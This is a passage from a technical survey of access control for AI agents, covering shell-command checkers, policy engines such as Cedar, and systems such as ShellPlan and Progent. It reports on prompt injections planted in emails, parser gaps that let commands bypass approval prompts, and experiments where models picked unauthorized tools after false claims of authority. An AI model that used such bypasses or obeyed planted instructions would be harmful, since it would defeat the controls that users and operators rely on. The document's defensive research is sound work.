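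Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two case studies. In the simpler one, an agent could play tic-tac-toe freely but needed permission to see or delete past games. In the other, an agent used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet to book a flight. Permission to read June's calendar did not let the agent read July's or add an event in June. The agent needed further permissions to book the chosen flight and to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for the API agent and the browser agent. But Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and created the permissions by hand, and they report no miss rate or false-block rate. The case studies show that enforcement works when the mappings are right, but they don't measure how often developers would get them right.

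The AC4A paper describes writing and maintaining the mappings as the system's most significant practical limitation. Someone outside the company that runs a website can write a configuration for it, as the researchers did for Outlook, but the configuration may break when the page changes. AC4A also cannot directly express a condition such as "check out only if the total is under $200". Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent given write permission to edit one event could later use it to delete another event on the same day.

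### Why shell commands are harder

A developer can write a permission function for a calendar because the calendar has a limited set of operations. But coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs text commands. The controller treats the shell as a single tool with one argument, which can contain a command to do almost anything.

Many products let users write rules as text patterns. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, for example, `Bash(aws *)` covers commands that begin with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud. Such a pattern is a poor guide to what a command will do, for several reasons.

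One line can chain several commands, so a harmless first command doesn't mean the rest are harmless. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, the documentation for another coding agent, describes splitting the line and checking each part. A deny rule applies if any part matches, while an allow rule applies only if every part does. *Sema Code* (2026) also checks each part against an allowlist. If a part isn't on the list, a language model looks for signs of injection before the user sees the approval prompt.

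A command can also be a wrapper that starts another command, for instance with a time limit. A familiar utility may only read files with some options but write to them with others. Scripts and interpreters are even harder to assess because their effects depend on code that may not appear in the command. An interpreter such as Python will run any program it receives, and Commey concludes that no check on its arguments can make it safe. A user who grants a broad rule for an interpreter therefore lets the agent run any code it writes.

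*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies canonicalization to this problem, with the stated goal of bounded normalization, "not full semantic recovery". Its checker removes wrappers, standardizes quotation marks and decodes simple disguises without running anything. It then parses the command, resolves its file paths and scores the risk. Commands with a middling score may go to a language model. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless commands, the false-block rate was 0.91 per cent. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.64 per cent. These figures imply that CARE missed about 24 per cent of the harmful commands.

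### When the checker and the shell disagree

A typical coding agent's checker parses a command and, if it approves, passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) measured what happens when the two readings differ. Each test gave a command to the unmodified checker of one of eight coding agents and separately ran it in Bash, a common shell, inside an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. A test counted as a violation if the checker allowed a command whose recorded effects broke the policy.

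Some violations came from parsing errors, such as treating a second command as part of the first. But every checker also failed on some commands it parsed correctly. One set of 55 cases used only inspection utilities that the policy allowed, with arguments that made them write files or start other programs. Continue's checker allowed 9 of these and Mistral Vibe's allowed 20. The other six allowed between 39 and 47.

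Blocking more commands did not reliably stop harmful ones. OpenAI's Codex referred about 23 per cent of ordinary read-only commands to the user, the highest rate of the eight, yet allowed 39 of the 55 harmful cases. Its checker was strict about the form of a command but did not examine what the arguments would make the utility do.

Li also counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval: 113 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 58 for ten mainstream coding agents. Three advisories for Claude Code involve the same failed assumption, that the checker would interpret a command the way the shell does.

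- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) covers a parsing error that let an untrusted command skip the confirmation prompt. Its severity is 8.7 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.20.
- GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) covers parsing errors in the check for read-only commands. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* gives its severity as 8.7 and the repaired version as 1.0.93.
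- OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) covers another parsing error that bypassed the confirmation prompt, this time with a severity of 7.7. According to Intruder, a security company, version 2.0.72 contains the repair.

In all three cases, an attacker first had to get untrusted content into the agent's context. Each fix corrected one misreading, but new ones can arise because two programs still interpret the same text.

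Li's own fix, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It accepts a restricted subset of Bash and converts each command into a structured plan. It checks the plan, including each utility's options, and then starts the programs directly without a shell. It refers anything it does not recognize to the user. ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 harmful test commands and referred 12 of 161 ordinary read-only commands (7.45 per cent).

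How much ShellPlan hindered agents depended on the model and on how the agent wrote its commands. With no person available to approve referred commands, six frontier models completed all 36 standard development tasks under ShellPlan. Across all ten models and a wider set of tasks, completion fell from 93 to 74 out of 100, mostly because smaller models could not find another way to do the work. In recorded sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, ShellPlan allowed 75.2 per cent of read-only steps. In sessions from another agent, OpenHands, it allowed none of 108, because every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan did not support.

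ShellPlan's guarantee also does not cover interpreters. When Li's policy allowed pytest, a program that runs a project's tests, 44 of the 398 commands ShellPlan let through had prohibited effects. All 44 were pytest runs, which execute the project's own code.

### When the object changes after the check

A controller can identify the right object and still approve the wrong action if the object changes before the tool runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the running example, another process might add confidential details to `summary.txt` after the user approves sending it to Alice, and the same call would then send her those details.

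*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines the gaps between an agent's successive tool calls. One of its repairs rewrites the user's prompt so that the agent is less likely to plan a vulnerable sequence. Another uses GPT-4o to label every ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a use. The agent then replaces each pair with a single tool that performs both steps without returning to the model in between. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the combined repairs reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent on a benchmark of 66 tasks. It also describes a study of ten open-source browser agents, which found the same problem when a web page changed between the agent's plan and its click.

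Commey's ZTAC checks again at the moment of use. When it approves a file, it records the file system's identifier for it. If the file it later opens for reading has a different identifier, the read fails. Each approval is likewise limited to a single agent, exact arguments and a particular object. It expires after ten minutes and works only once.

An earlier version of ZTAC tied approvals only to the text of the request. After a reviewer approved a commit, which saves a set of changes to a code repository, the agent could add other changes before using the approval. Commey fixed this by including the state of the repository in the approval. This was one of eight flaws he found in his own system, seven of which came from confusing a name with the object it names.

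Faramesh's fingerprint would not detect the altered summary if the call contained only a file name, since the name stays the same. Its permits also include a fingerprint of the system's state, but this helps only if the recorded state covers the file. For the mail example, the controller could store the address it found for Alice and a hash of the approved text, then compare both with the current values just before sending. When an outside service holds the object, the controller needs that service to reject the request if the object has changed.

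### Keeping the policy's limits in the implementation

The user's grant may pass through a written policy, a credential and a tool's own checks before anything happens, and each translation can lose a restriction. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the whole chain must meet: every effect that the implementation allows must be one that the policy allows. In symbols,

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would permit. The mapping α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example from a network request to "send this document to this person". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows.

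In the running example, P lets the assistant mail the summary, S, to Alice, so

⟦P⟧ = {send S to Alice}.

With the general mail credential from the earlier example, "may mail the summary to Alice" shrinks to "may send mail", and the allowed effects become

α(E(M(P))) = {send S to Alice, send S to Bob, send the full records to Alice, …}.

The second and third effects are not in ⟦P⟧, so the implementation fails the condition even if the assistant never sends either message. The implementation meets the condition only if the mail service receives and enforces the limits on recipient and content, or another component enforces them before the request reaches the service.

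Li found a similar loss in Codex. A user could choose a read-only sandbox and also write a rule allowing certain inspection commands. When every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran it outside the read-only sandbox. The sandbox on its own prevented lasting file changes in all 55 of Li's utility cases, but the allow rules switched it off in 39 of them. Li's fix is to separate approval from confinement, so that approving a command never weakens the sandbox.

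The condition does not require permitted mail to be sent, since an implementation that blocked all mail would also satisfy it. It also does not show that P matches what the user wanted. Zhou and Zhang explain that software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the effects use a suitably limited formal language, no effect escapes the controls, and the mapping α errs on the side of including too much. For example, if it is unclear whether a mailing list includes Bob, α must treat him as included.

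### Effect contracts

To apply this condition, a controller needs a description of what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data and what it may change in outside systems. A contract for the mail tool might be:

| Part of the contract | Possible effects of `send_message` |
|---|---|
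| Resources read | The address book, and any attached files |
| Data sent | The subject, the body and any attachments |
| Recipients | Every address given, including all members of a mailing list |
| Changes | A new message in the sender's "Sent" folder |

The controller could compare these entries with the grant before the call runs. The entries would show that a mailing list can add recipients, information missing from the tool's schema.

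If a contract lists effects that the tool cannot have, the controller will block legitimate work, and if it omits an effect, the controller may miss a violation. ShellPlan's utility specifications are a narrow form of effect contract, and they give some idea of the work involved in getting one right. Li wrote them for 20 core utilities and checked 1,213 options against the actual programs. The first round of checks found nine mismatches in how options consumed the words after them, and the last found none. ShellPlan still had no specification for `nl`, which numbers the lines of a file, and this omission caused 68 referrals in the recorded sessions.

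Remote services are harder to describe because outsiders usually cannot inspect their code. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the developer's description with trial runs in a sandbox and records of outgoing data. None of these sources is complete; a trial run, for example, reveals only the behaviour it triggers. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend marking uncertain effects in the contract.

Contracts also go out of date. If the mail provider starts sending a copy of every message to an outside archive, `send_message` keeps the same name and arguments but discloses the summary to another party. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing code, specifications and network behaviour after each update, then checking whether existing grants cover any new effect. In the example, the user agreed to share the summary with Alice, so the archive would need separate approval.

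## Checking calls against written rules

Once a controller has worked out what a call would do, it can compare the call with rules that people wrote in advance. Security engineers call the program that does this a rule engine or policy engine. The engine decides without a language model, so the same request with the same data always gets the same answer, even if persuasive text led the agent to make the request.

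### How a rule engine decides

The engine needs to know who is making the request, which tool the agent wants to run, with which arguments, and in what context. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a platform for running agents called Bedrock AgentCore. It includes a gateway, a server that sits between agents and their tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a refund through this gateway, which receives a signed token identifying the user and a tool call asking to refund $450 on an order. The gateway combines the two into a request with four parts:

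- the principal, here the user named in the token
- the action, here the refund tool
- the resource, here the gateway itself
- the context, here the order number and the amount

Other facts in the token, such as the user's role, become tags on the principal. The engine then compares the request with rules written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization. Each rule permits or forbids certain actions for certain principals and can add conditions, such as requiring an amount under $500.

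According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine evaluates each rule separately and then combines the results:

1. If any forbid rule matches, it denies the call.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, it allows the call.
3. If no rule matches, it denies the call.

The last step is default deny, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The order of the rules doesn't matter. A security team can forbid something for a whole organization, and no other team's permit rule can override it.

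After a denial, the agent receives an error instead of the tool's result. In an example from AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, policy blocked the call because no rule applied to it, and the error included this explanation.

*SEAgent*, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), sorts its rules from most to least specific and applies the first one that matches. This makes exceptions easy to write, because a narrow permission can override a broad prohibition. If no rule matches, *SEAgent* allows the action, so an agent can use a dangerous tool that nobody wrote a rule for.

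### Three calls from the running example

A small policy for the office assistant, in simplified Cedar, might be:

```
permit(action == "read_records")
  when { context.input.folder == "approved" };

permit(action == "find_contact")
  when { context.input.name == "Alice" };

permit(action == "send_message")
  when { context.input.to.contains("alice@partner.example") };

forbid(action == "send_message")
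  unless { ["alice@partner.example"].containsAll(context.input.to) };
```

The permit rule for mail requires Alice to be among the recipients. The forbid rule applies unless every recipient is Alice.

| Proposed call | Permit rule matches | Forbid rule matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message to Alice | Yes | No | Allow |
| Send a message to Alice and Bob | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Delete the approved records | No | No | Deny by default |

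The mail permission is too loose, since a message to Alice and Bob satisfies it, and only the forbid rule stops that message. No rule mentions deletion, so the engine denies it, whereas SEAgent would allow it by default.

Because the policy contains Alice's actual address, it also stops an attack that ACE does not, in which a malicious directory app supplies Bob's address instead. This works only if someone has put the right address in the policy.

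### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns the roles to people or programs. Microsoft uses it for agents in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building them. Foundry gives each agent its own identity, and an administrator assigns roles to that identity. When the agent calls a tool such as a storage service, Foundry issues an access token limited to what those roles allow. Roles are easy to review, but they are coarse. A "records assistant" role could include the mail tool, but the company would have to create a role for each recipient to allow messages to Alice and block messages to Bob.

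Attribute-based access control uses facts about the user, the tool, the call or the circumstances to decide whether to allow a call. The policy above is attribute-based because it depends on the folder, the contact's name and the recipients. A role can be one of the attributes, so many systems combine the two methods.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribute-based system that developers can add to an existing agent with about ten lines of code. A client in the agent program sends each proposed call to a central server and carries out the server's decision. Policies can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments, the target address and the session's history. The server can apply written rules, consult a language model or refer the call to a person. One server can supervise many agents at once. Luo and colleagues report no miss rate, false-block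 rate or overhead, so it is unclear how well the system works in practice.

An attribute is only as reliable as its source. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a sample rule that allows bulk discounts for premium customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from the signed token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity comes from the model's own call, so the rule can limit the quantity but cannot show that the customer asked for it.

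*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers under a written company policy. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy prohibits. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with a check that read the booking database, and in at most one of 16 without it.

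### AgentSpec

A policy engine like Cedar only allows or denies. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a rule language with a wider choice of responses. Each rule has a trigger, a set of predicates and one or more enforcement actions. A rule for the office assistant might be:

```
rule @check_recipients
trigger send_message
check !all_recipients_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
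```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. It can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The predicates are true-or-false tests that developers write as ordinary Python functions. All of them must hold for the rule to take effect. The exclamation mark means "not", so this rule applies when at least one recipient lacks approval.

AgentSpec then carries out one of four kinds of enforcement action. `stop` ends the task. `user_inspection` asks the user whether to continue. `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it is about to break and has it plan a different action. `invoke_action` runs a predefined action instead, such as slowing a car down. If no rule applies, the agent's action goes ahead, so AgentSpec works as a list of prohibitions unless someone writes a rule that covers all other actions.

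The software connects to LangChain's agent framework at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. Wang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of agent.

The first test used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90 per cent of unsafe executions, and the share does exceed 90 per cent if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Results also varied by category, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs for side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

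The robot test used household tasks with ten kinds of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The rules cut the share of hazardous tasks the agent completed from as much as 78.57 per cent in a category to zero. The success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. One rule, which stops the robot pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, covered 96 risky scenarios. The driving test used eight scenarios in which a simulated car had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. The car obeyed the relevant rules in every run.

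The checks added little delay. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose whole runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. Asking a user or a language model takes much longer.

Wang and colleagues wrote the programming rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, and took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. The results therefore show that the language can express many kinds of rule, but they are weaker evidence about risks the policy writer did not foresee.

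### Cedar in agent gateways

Cedar has moved further into commercial use. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that any customer could attach Cedar policies to an AgentCore gateway. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced in August that the policies could also cover 12 operations on agents' stored memories, so a company can now use the same language to control which tools an agent calls and whose memories it reads.

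Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which makes it less expressive than Python but easier to analyse. Software can translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and prove things about every possible request. AWS gives several examples of what this analysis finds:

- A permit rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" can never match.
- A rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids them refunds under $500. The permission has no effect because the prohibition always wins.
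- A discount rule excludes limited-edition products. An editor narrows the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition looks stricter, but the rule now permits more, including an order for 73 units.

Analysis can't determine whether a rule matches what its author wanted. In an example from AWS's documentation, the stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so the engine would always deny a refund of exactly $500. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of declarative rules for agents, also distinguishes determinism from correctness. It recommends checking whether test scenarios exercise every rule, having independent people write some of the scenarios, and using mutation tests, which deliberately alter a rule to see whether existing tests detect the change. AgentCore also has a log-only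 mode, which records the engine's decisions without blocking any calls.

The gateway doesn't support every rule a company might want. AWS lists no support for regular expressions, a standard way to describe text patterns, or for comparing dates. A sample rule in AWS's explanation of why it chose Cedar forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, which requires comparing dates. A customer who wanted this rule would have to check the date elsewhere, such as in the refund tool.

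### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

An agent usually begins by requesting a list of its tools. A gateway can leave some tools off the list, so the model never sees them, or it can list them and refuse the calls. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing both. Its method derives a short-lived set of permissions from the user's request and combines it with the gateway's existing policy to filter the tools before planning and to check the arguments and effects of each call.

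Hiding a tool prevents the model from selecting it. It also keeps the tool's description, which an attacker may have poisoned, out of the model's context. But the gateway must decide whether to hide a tool before there are any arguments to check. AWS therefore lists a tool if the policy would permit a call to it in at least some circumstances. The office assistant would see the mail tool because the assistant is allowed to write to Alice, so only a check on the actual call can stop a message to Bob.

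Refusal is also still necessary because a model can name a tool that is not on its list, whether it invents the name or takes it from a planted instruction. The call-time check also gives the agent a reason for the refusal, whereas an agent that cannot see a tool may be unable to tell the user that a permission is missing.

Neither method helps with traffic that the engine does not check. AgentCore's policies cover MCP tools but not the prompts and resources, such as files, that an MCP server can also offer. AWS states that the gateway always allows requests for those. If a company published its records as MCP resources, the rule limiting the assistant to the approved folder would not apply to them, and the system would fail the requirement of complete mediation.

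### The "Prompts Don't Protect" experiment

A developer could skip the gateway and tell the model which tools it may use. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well this works. The experiment used 507 tool descriptions based on services such as Stripe and GitHub, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. Every agent had permission for one domain, and in each of 200 tasks it faced pressure to use a tool from another. For example, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund.

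Uppala ran 50 tasks for each of four tactics: asking directly for the forbidden operation, implying it, claiming special authority, and starting with a harmless request before moving to the forbidden one. Every task ran under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools from both domains, 71 to 182 in all, and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that named every authorized tool and prohibited the rest. In the third, a proxy outside the model removed the unauthorized tools from the list.

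The share of tasks in which each model chose an unauthorized tool was:

| Model | No guidance | Explicit list in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives 48 to 68 per cent as the range for models under explicit instructions, but its methods and results show that this range is for models given no guidance. With instructions, the range was 4 to 37 per cent. Claims of authority worked especially well on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose an unauthorized tool in 96 per cent of tasks with such claims when it had no guidance and 22 per cent when it had the list.

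These rates probably overstate how often a deployed agent would do this, because the experiment forced the models to choose a tool and gave them no way to decline. In a follow-up, Uppala let the models respond without calling a tool and gave them 100 requests that their authorized tools could not satisfy. When only the prompt restricted the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama. All three are also small models, much less capable than the strongest ones now available.

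The proxy's rate is zero by design, because a model cannot select a tool that is not on its list. This holds for any model, which is the main argument for the proxy, but the rate does not measure misuse of the tools that remain. The proxy also checks each call against the agent's permitted domains, in case the model names a hidden tool. In a local test, producing a filtered list took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds.

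Filtering had mixed effects on ordinary work. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate was higher with the proxy than with the prompt (82.1 against 77.9 per cent), but Qwen's was lower (48.6 against 60.7 per cent). Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 20 per cent in every condition. The proxy refused no authorized calls, so Uppala attributes the differences to how the models reacted to a changed list of tools.

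The proxy assumes that the service issuing the agents' identity tokens is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. An attacker who stole the key that signs the tokens could claim any role. The proxy also does not protect against malicious tool descriptions in the registry, or against an agent that passes its task to another agent with broader permissions. Because it decides by domain, it would apply the wrong rules to a tool with the wrong domain label.

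### What happens after a refusal

In several tests, rules increased the number of tasks completed, even though a refused call leaves the agent with an unfinished task. Reddy and colleagues explain that this can happen because many tools in the τ²-bench airline tasks carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that company policy prohibits. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. A check before the call turns such a silent failure into an error that the agent can respond to.

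Adding four checks to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini raised its success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A second set of runs on the same tasks gave nearly the same gain. Almost all of the gain came from the check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A check on baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, only 2 of them correctly, and removing it from the larger set of five candidate checks improved results. Both checks were deterministic, but the cancellation check encoded the airline's policy better.

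In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and a medical records assistant. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 per cent of the airline tasks and 21 per cent of the car tasks. It did so in 39 per cent of the medical tasks with generic web-request tools, which mirror the original benchmark's design, and in 23 per cent with eight more specific tools that the researchers built. On medical tasks designed to provoke a violation, the rates were 78 per cent with the generic tools and 62 per cent with the specific ones. Enforcing the rules in code reduced all of these rates to zero by construction. Task success rose from 59 to 72 per cent for the car assistant and from 59 to 67 per cent for the medical assistant with the specific tools, though the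 generic tools had reached 64 per cent without enforcement. For the airline assistant, it rose only from 68 to 70 per cent, which could easily be chance.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the wording of their refusals helps the agent try something else, because the error messages explain which requirement it broke. The evidence for this is limited. *LEANGUARD* (2026), whose refusals also identify the unmet requirement, found no significant change in task success on τ²-bench. Reddy and colleagues did not compare informative refusals with plain ones, and in one of their tasks the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

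The designer must also decide what happens when a check itself crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through and recorded the error, so that a bug would not block legitimate work. This suits an experiment on task success but is risky for a controller that has to stop attacks, because anything that crashes the check also disables it.

### What exact rules cannot catch

An agent can use a permitted call for the wrong purpose. The policy for the office assistant allows any message to Alice, so the engine would let the assistant send her the full records instead of the summary. AWS's refund rule would likewise accept a $450 refund that the customer was not owed.

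Sometimes another attribute solves the problem. The controller could compare the message with a hash of the approved summary, or look up whether the customer returned the goods. But the engine must have access to that attribute. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, the conditions in an AgentCore policy can use the tool's input and the user's tags but no other context, except that rules using AWS's content classifiers can also read a tool's output. A company that keeps its return records in a separate database would have to add the information to the user's token or do the check in the tool.

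Other conditions are hard to express as attributes. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for their three assistants and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent. Nearly all of these needed only simple measures, such as validating arguments or asking for confirmation. The remaining requirements fell into four groups: the agent's tone, a ban on invented information, the order of a conversation, and anything that needed common sense. One airline rule, for instance, tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer writes "compensation", but this would fail a customer who asks for "something for my trouble".

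A language model wrote the medical assistant's requirements. The 74 per cent figure applies to agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, and would probably be lower for a general-purpose agent. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only seven stated requirements precise enough to verify, and one of those was for general-purpose agents.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that checking each call before it runs can't enforce some rules, even with perfect information. Such a check can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point, so that blocking one call prevents it. A daily spending cap meets this condition, although the engine must keep a record of earlier payments. The rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't, because no violation has occurred when the agent proposes the payment, and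 the controller can't take the payment back once it has gone through.

Ray also separates conditions that software can check exactly, such as a spending cap, from those that depend on meaning, such as whether an email contains personal information. Only a fallible judge can assess the second kind, which brings back the tradeoff between misses and false blocks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces that customers can combine the two by writing policies that use the results of classifiers for harmful content and sensitive information. The engine applies such a rule consistently, but the classifier's misses and false blocks carry over to the rule.

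## Writing, deriving and updating the rules

A rule engine can enforce only the rules it has, so its protection depends on where those rules come from. In most of the examples so far, people wrote the rules before any request arrived. Some other systems use a language model to derive a policy from each request. Others learn a policy from recorded runs, or choose the smallest set of existing permissions that covers the agent's plan.

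| Origin of the policy | What it draws on | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | The author's knowledge of the tools and requirements | The author's foresight and the wording of each rule |
| Derived from the task | The user's request and other trusted context | The model's reading of the request and the developer's choice of what to trust |
| Learned from recorded runs | Logs of normal use, sometimes with attacks added | The logs, which must cover legitimate use without teaching the system to accept attacks |
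| Chosen from existing scopes | The agent's plan and the service's list of permissions | The service's documentation and the person who approves the choice |

Hand-written rules suit limits that hold for every task, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount. Limits that depend on the request are harder to write in advance. The office assistant should be allowed to email Alice for one task but not for the next, and an administrator can't edit the policy each time. Some permitted values are also too numerous to list. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant whose policy would have to name every possible destination and landmark.

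### A new policy for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for every request. The model sees the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and any other context the developer has chosen to trust. The prototype manages files and email on a Linux computer. Its trusted context includes file names and email addresses but not the contents of files or messages, so an instruction in the body of an email cannot influence the policy. The developer still has to choose this context carefully, because even an email address could in principle carry an instruction.

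For each function, the policy specifies whether the agent may call it, a pattern that the arguments must match, and a reason in plain English. In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and it prohibits deletion. Ordinary code enforces these rules and gives the agent the reason for each refusal.

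The example also shows how a generated rule can be slightly wrong. Its pattern for company addresses tests whether an address contains the company's domain, not whether the address ends with it, so some outside addresses could pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a future version could replace such patterns with simpler tests, such as whether a value ends with given text.

They tested the prototype on 20 tasks that required some judgement, such as backing up "important" files. Without any policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize mail. Conseca blocked the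 forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Because this test used a single planted message, it is weak evidence of how often Conseca would miss an attack.

Conseca finishes the policy before the agent has read any untrusted data. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager requests in an email, the model has to predict which functions the agent will need.

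### How Progent updates a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. As in Cedar, forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can end the run, refer the call to the user or, by default, return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

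A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, both of which Progent trusts. After each tool call, Progent goes through three steps:

1. A model decides whether the call might have revealed something relevant to the policy. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so an injection in the result cannot affect this decision.
2. If an update might be necessary, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
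3. A solver compares the proposed policy with the current one to determine whether it would allow anything new.

For the third step, let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. An update that leaves the set unchanged counts as a narrowing. One that removes a permission and adds a different one counts as an expansion, even if the new policy allows fewer calls overall.

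Progent cannot compare the two sets call by call, because a text argument can take an unlimited number of values. Instead, it turns each policy into a logical formula for each tool. The formula Φ(v) is true for arguments v if no forbid rule applies to them and at least one allow rule does. Progent then uses Z3, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none, to look for arguments that satisfy

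Φ_P′(v) ∧ ¬Φ_P(v).

Any solution is a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If Z3 proves that no tool has such a call, the update is a narrowing. For the office assistant, replacing "any address at the partner company" with "Alice's address" is a narrowing. For the reverse change, Z3 could return the address of one of Alice's colleagues, which would prove that the update is an expansion.

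Progent applies a rule update automatically if it narrows the agent's permissions. If the update expands them, it goes to an approver, which can be a person or a setting that accepts all expansions, rejects all of them, or decides based on the tool.

### One task, five policies

Shi and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The actions are to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account.

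| Policy | New information | Calls allowed | Type of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | The user's request | Search for an email with the given sender and subject | First policy |
| P₂ | The to-do list | Also read emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages | Expansion, which needs approval |
| P₃ | The user's Slack name, `alice` | As P₂, but Slack messages may go only to `alice` | Narrowing, applied automatically |
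| P₄ | Twenty recent emails, one containing an injection | Same as P₃ | No change |
| P₅ | The error from a blocked call | Same as P₄ | No change |

The injection tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model that proposes updates may detect the attack and leave the policy unchanged. If it instead proposes permission to send email, Z3 classifies the update as an expansion and the approver can reject it. The agent then tries to forward the inbox, but P₄ has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent reads the error, returns to the task and posts the summary to `alice`, which P₅ allows.

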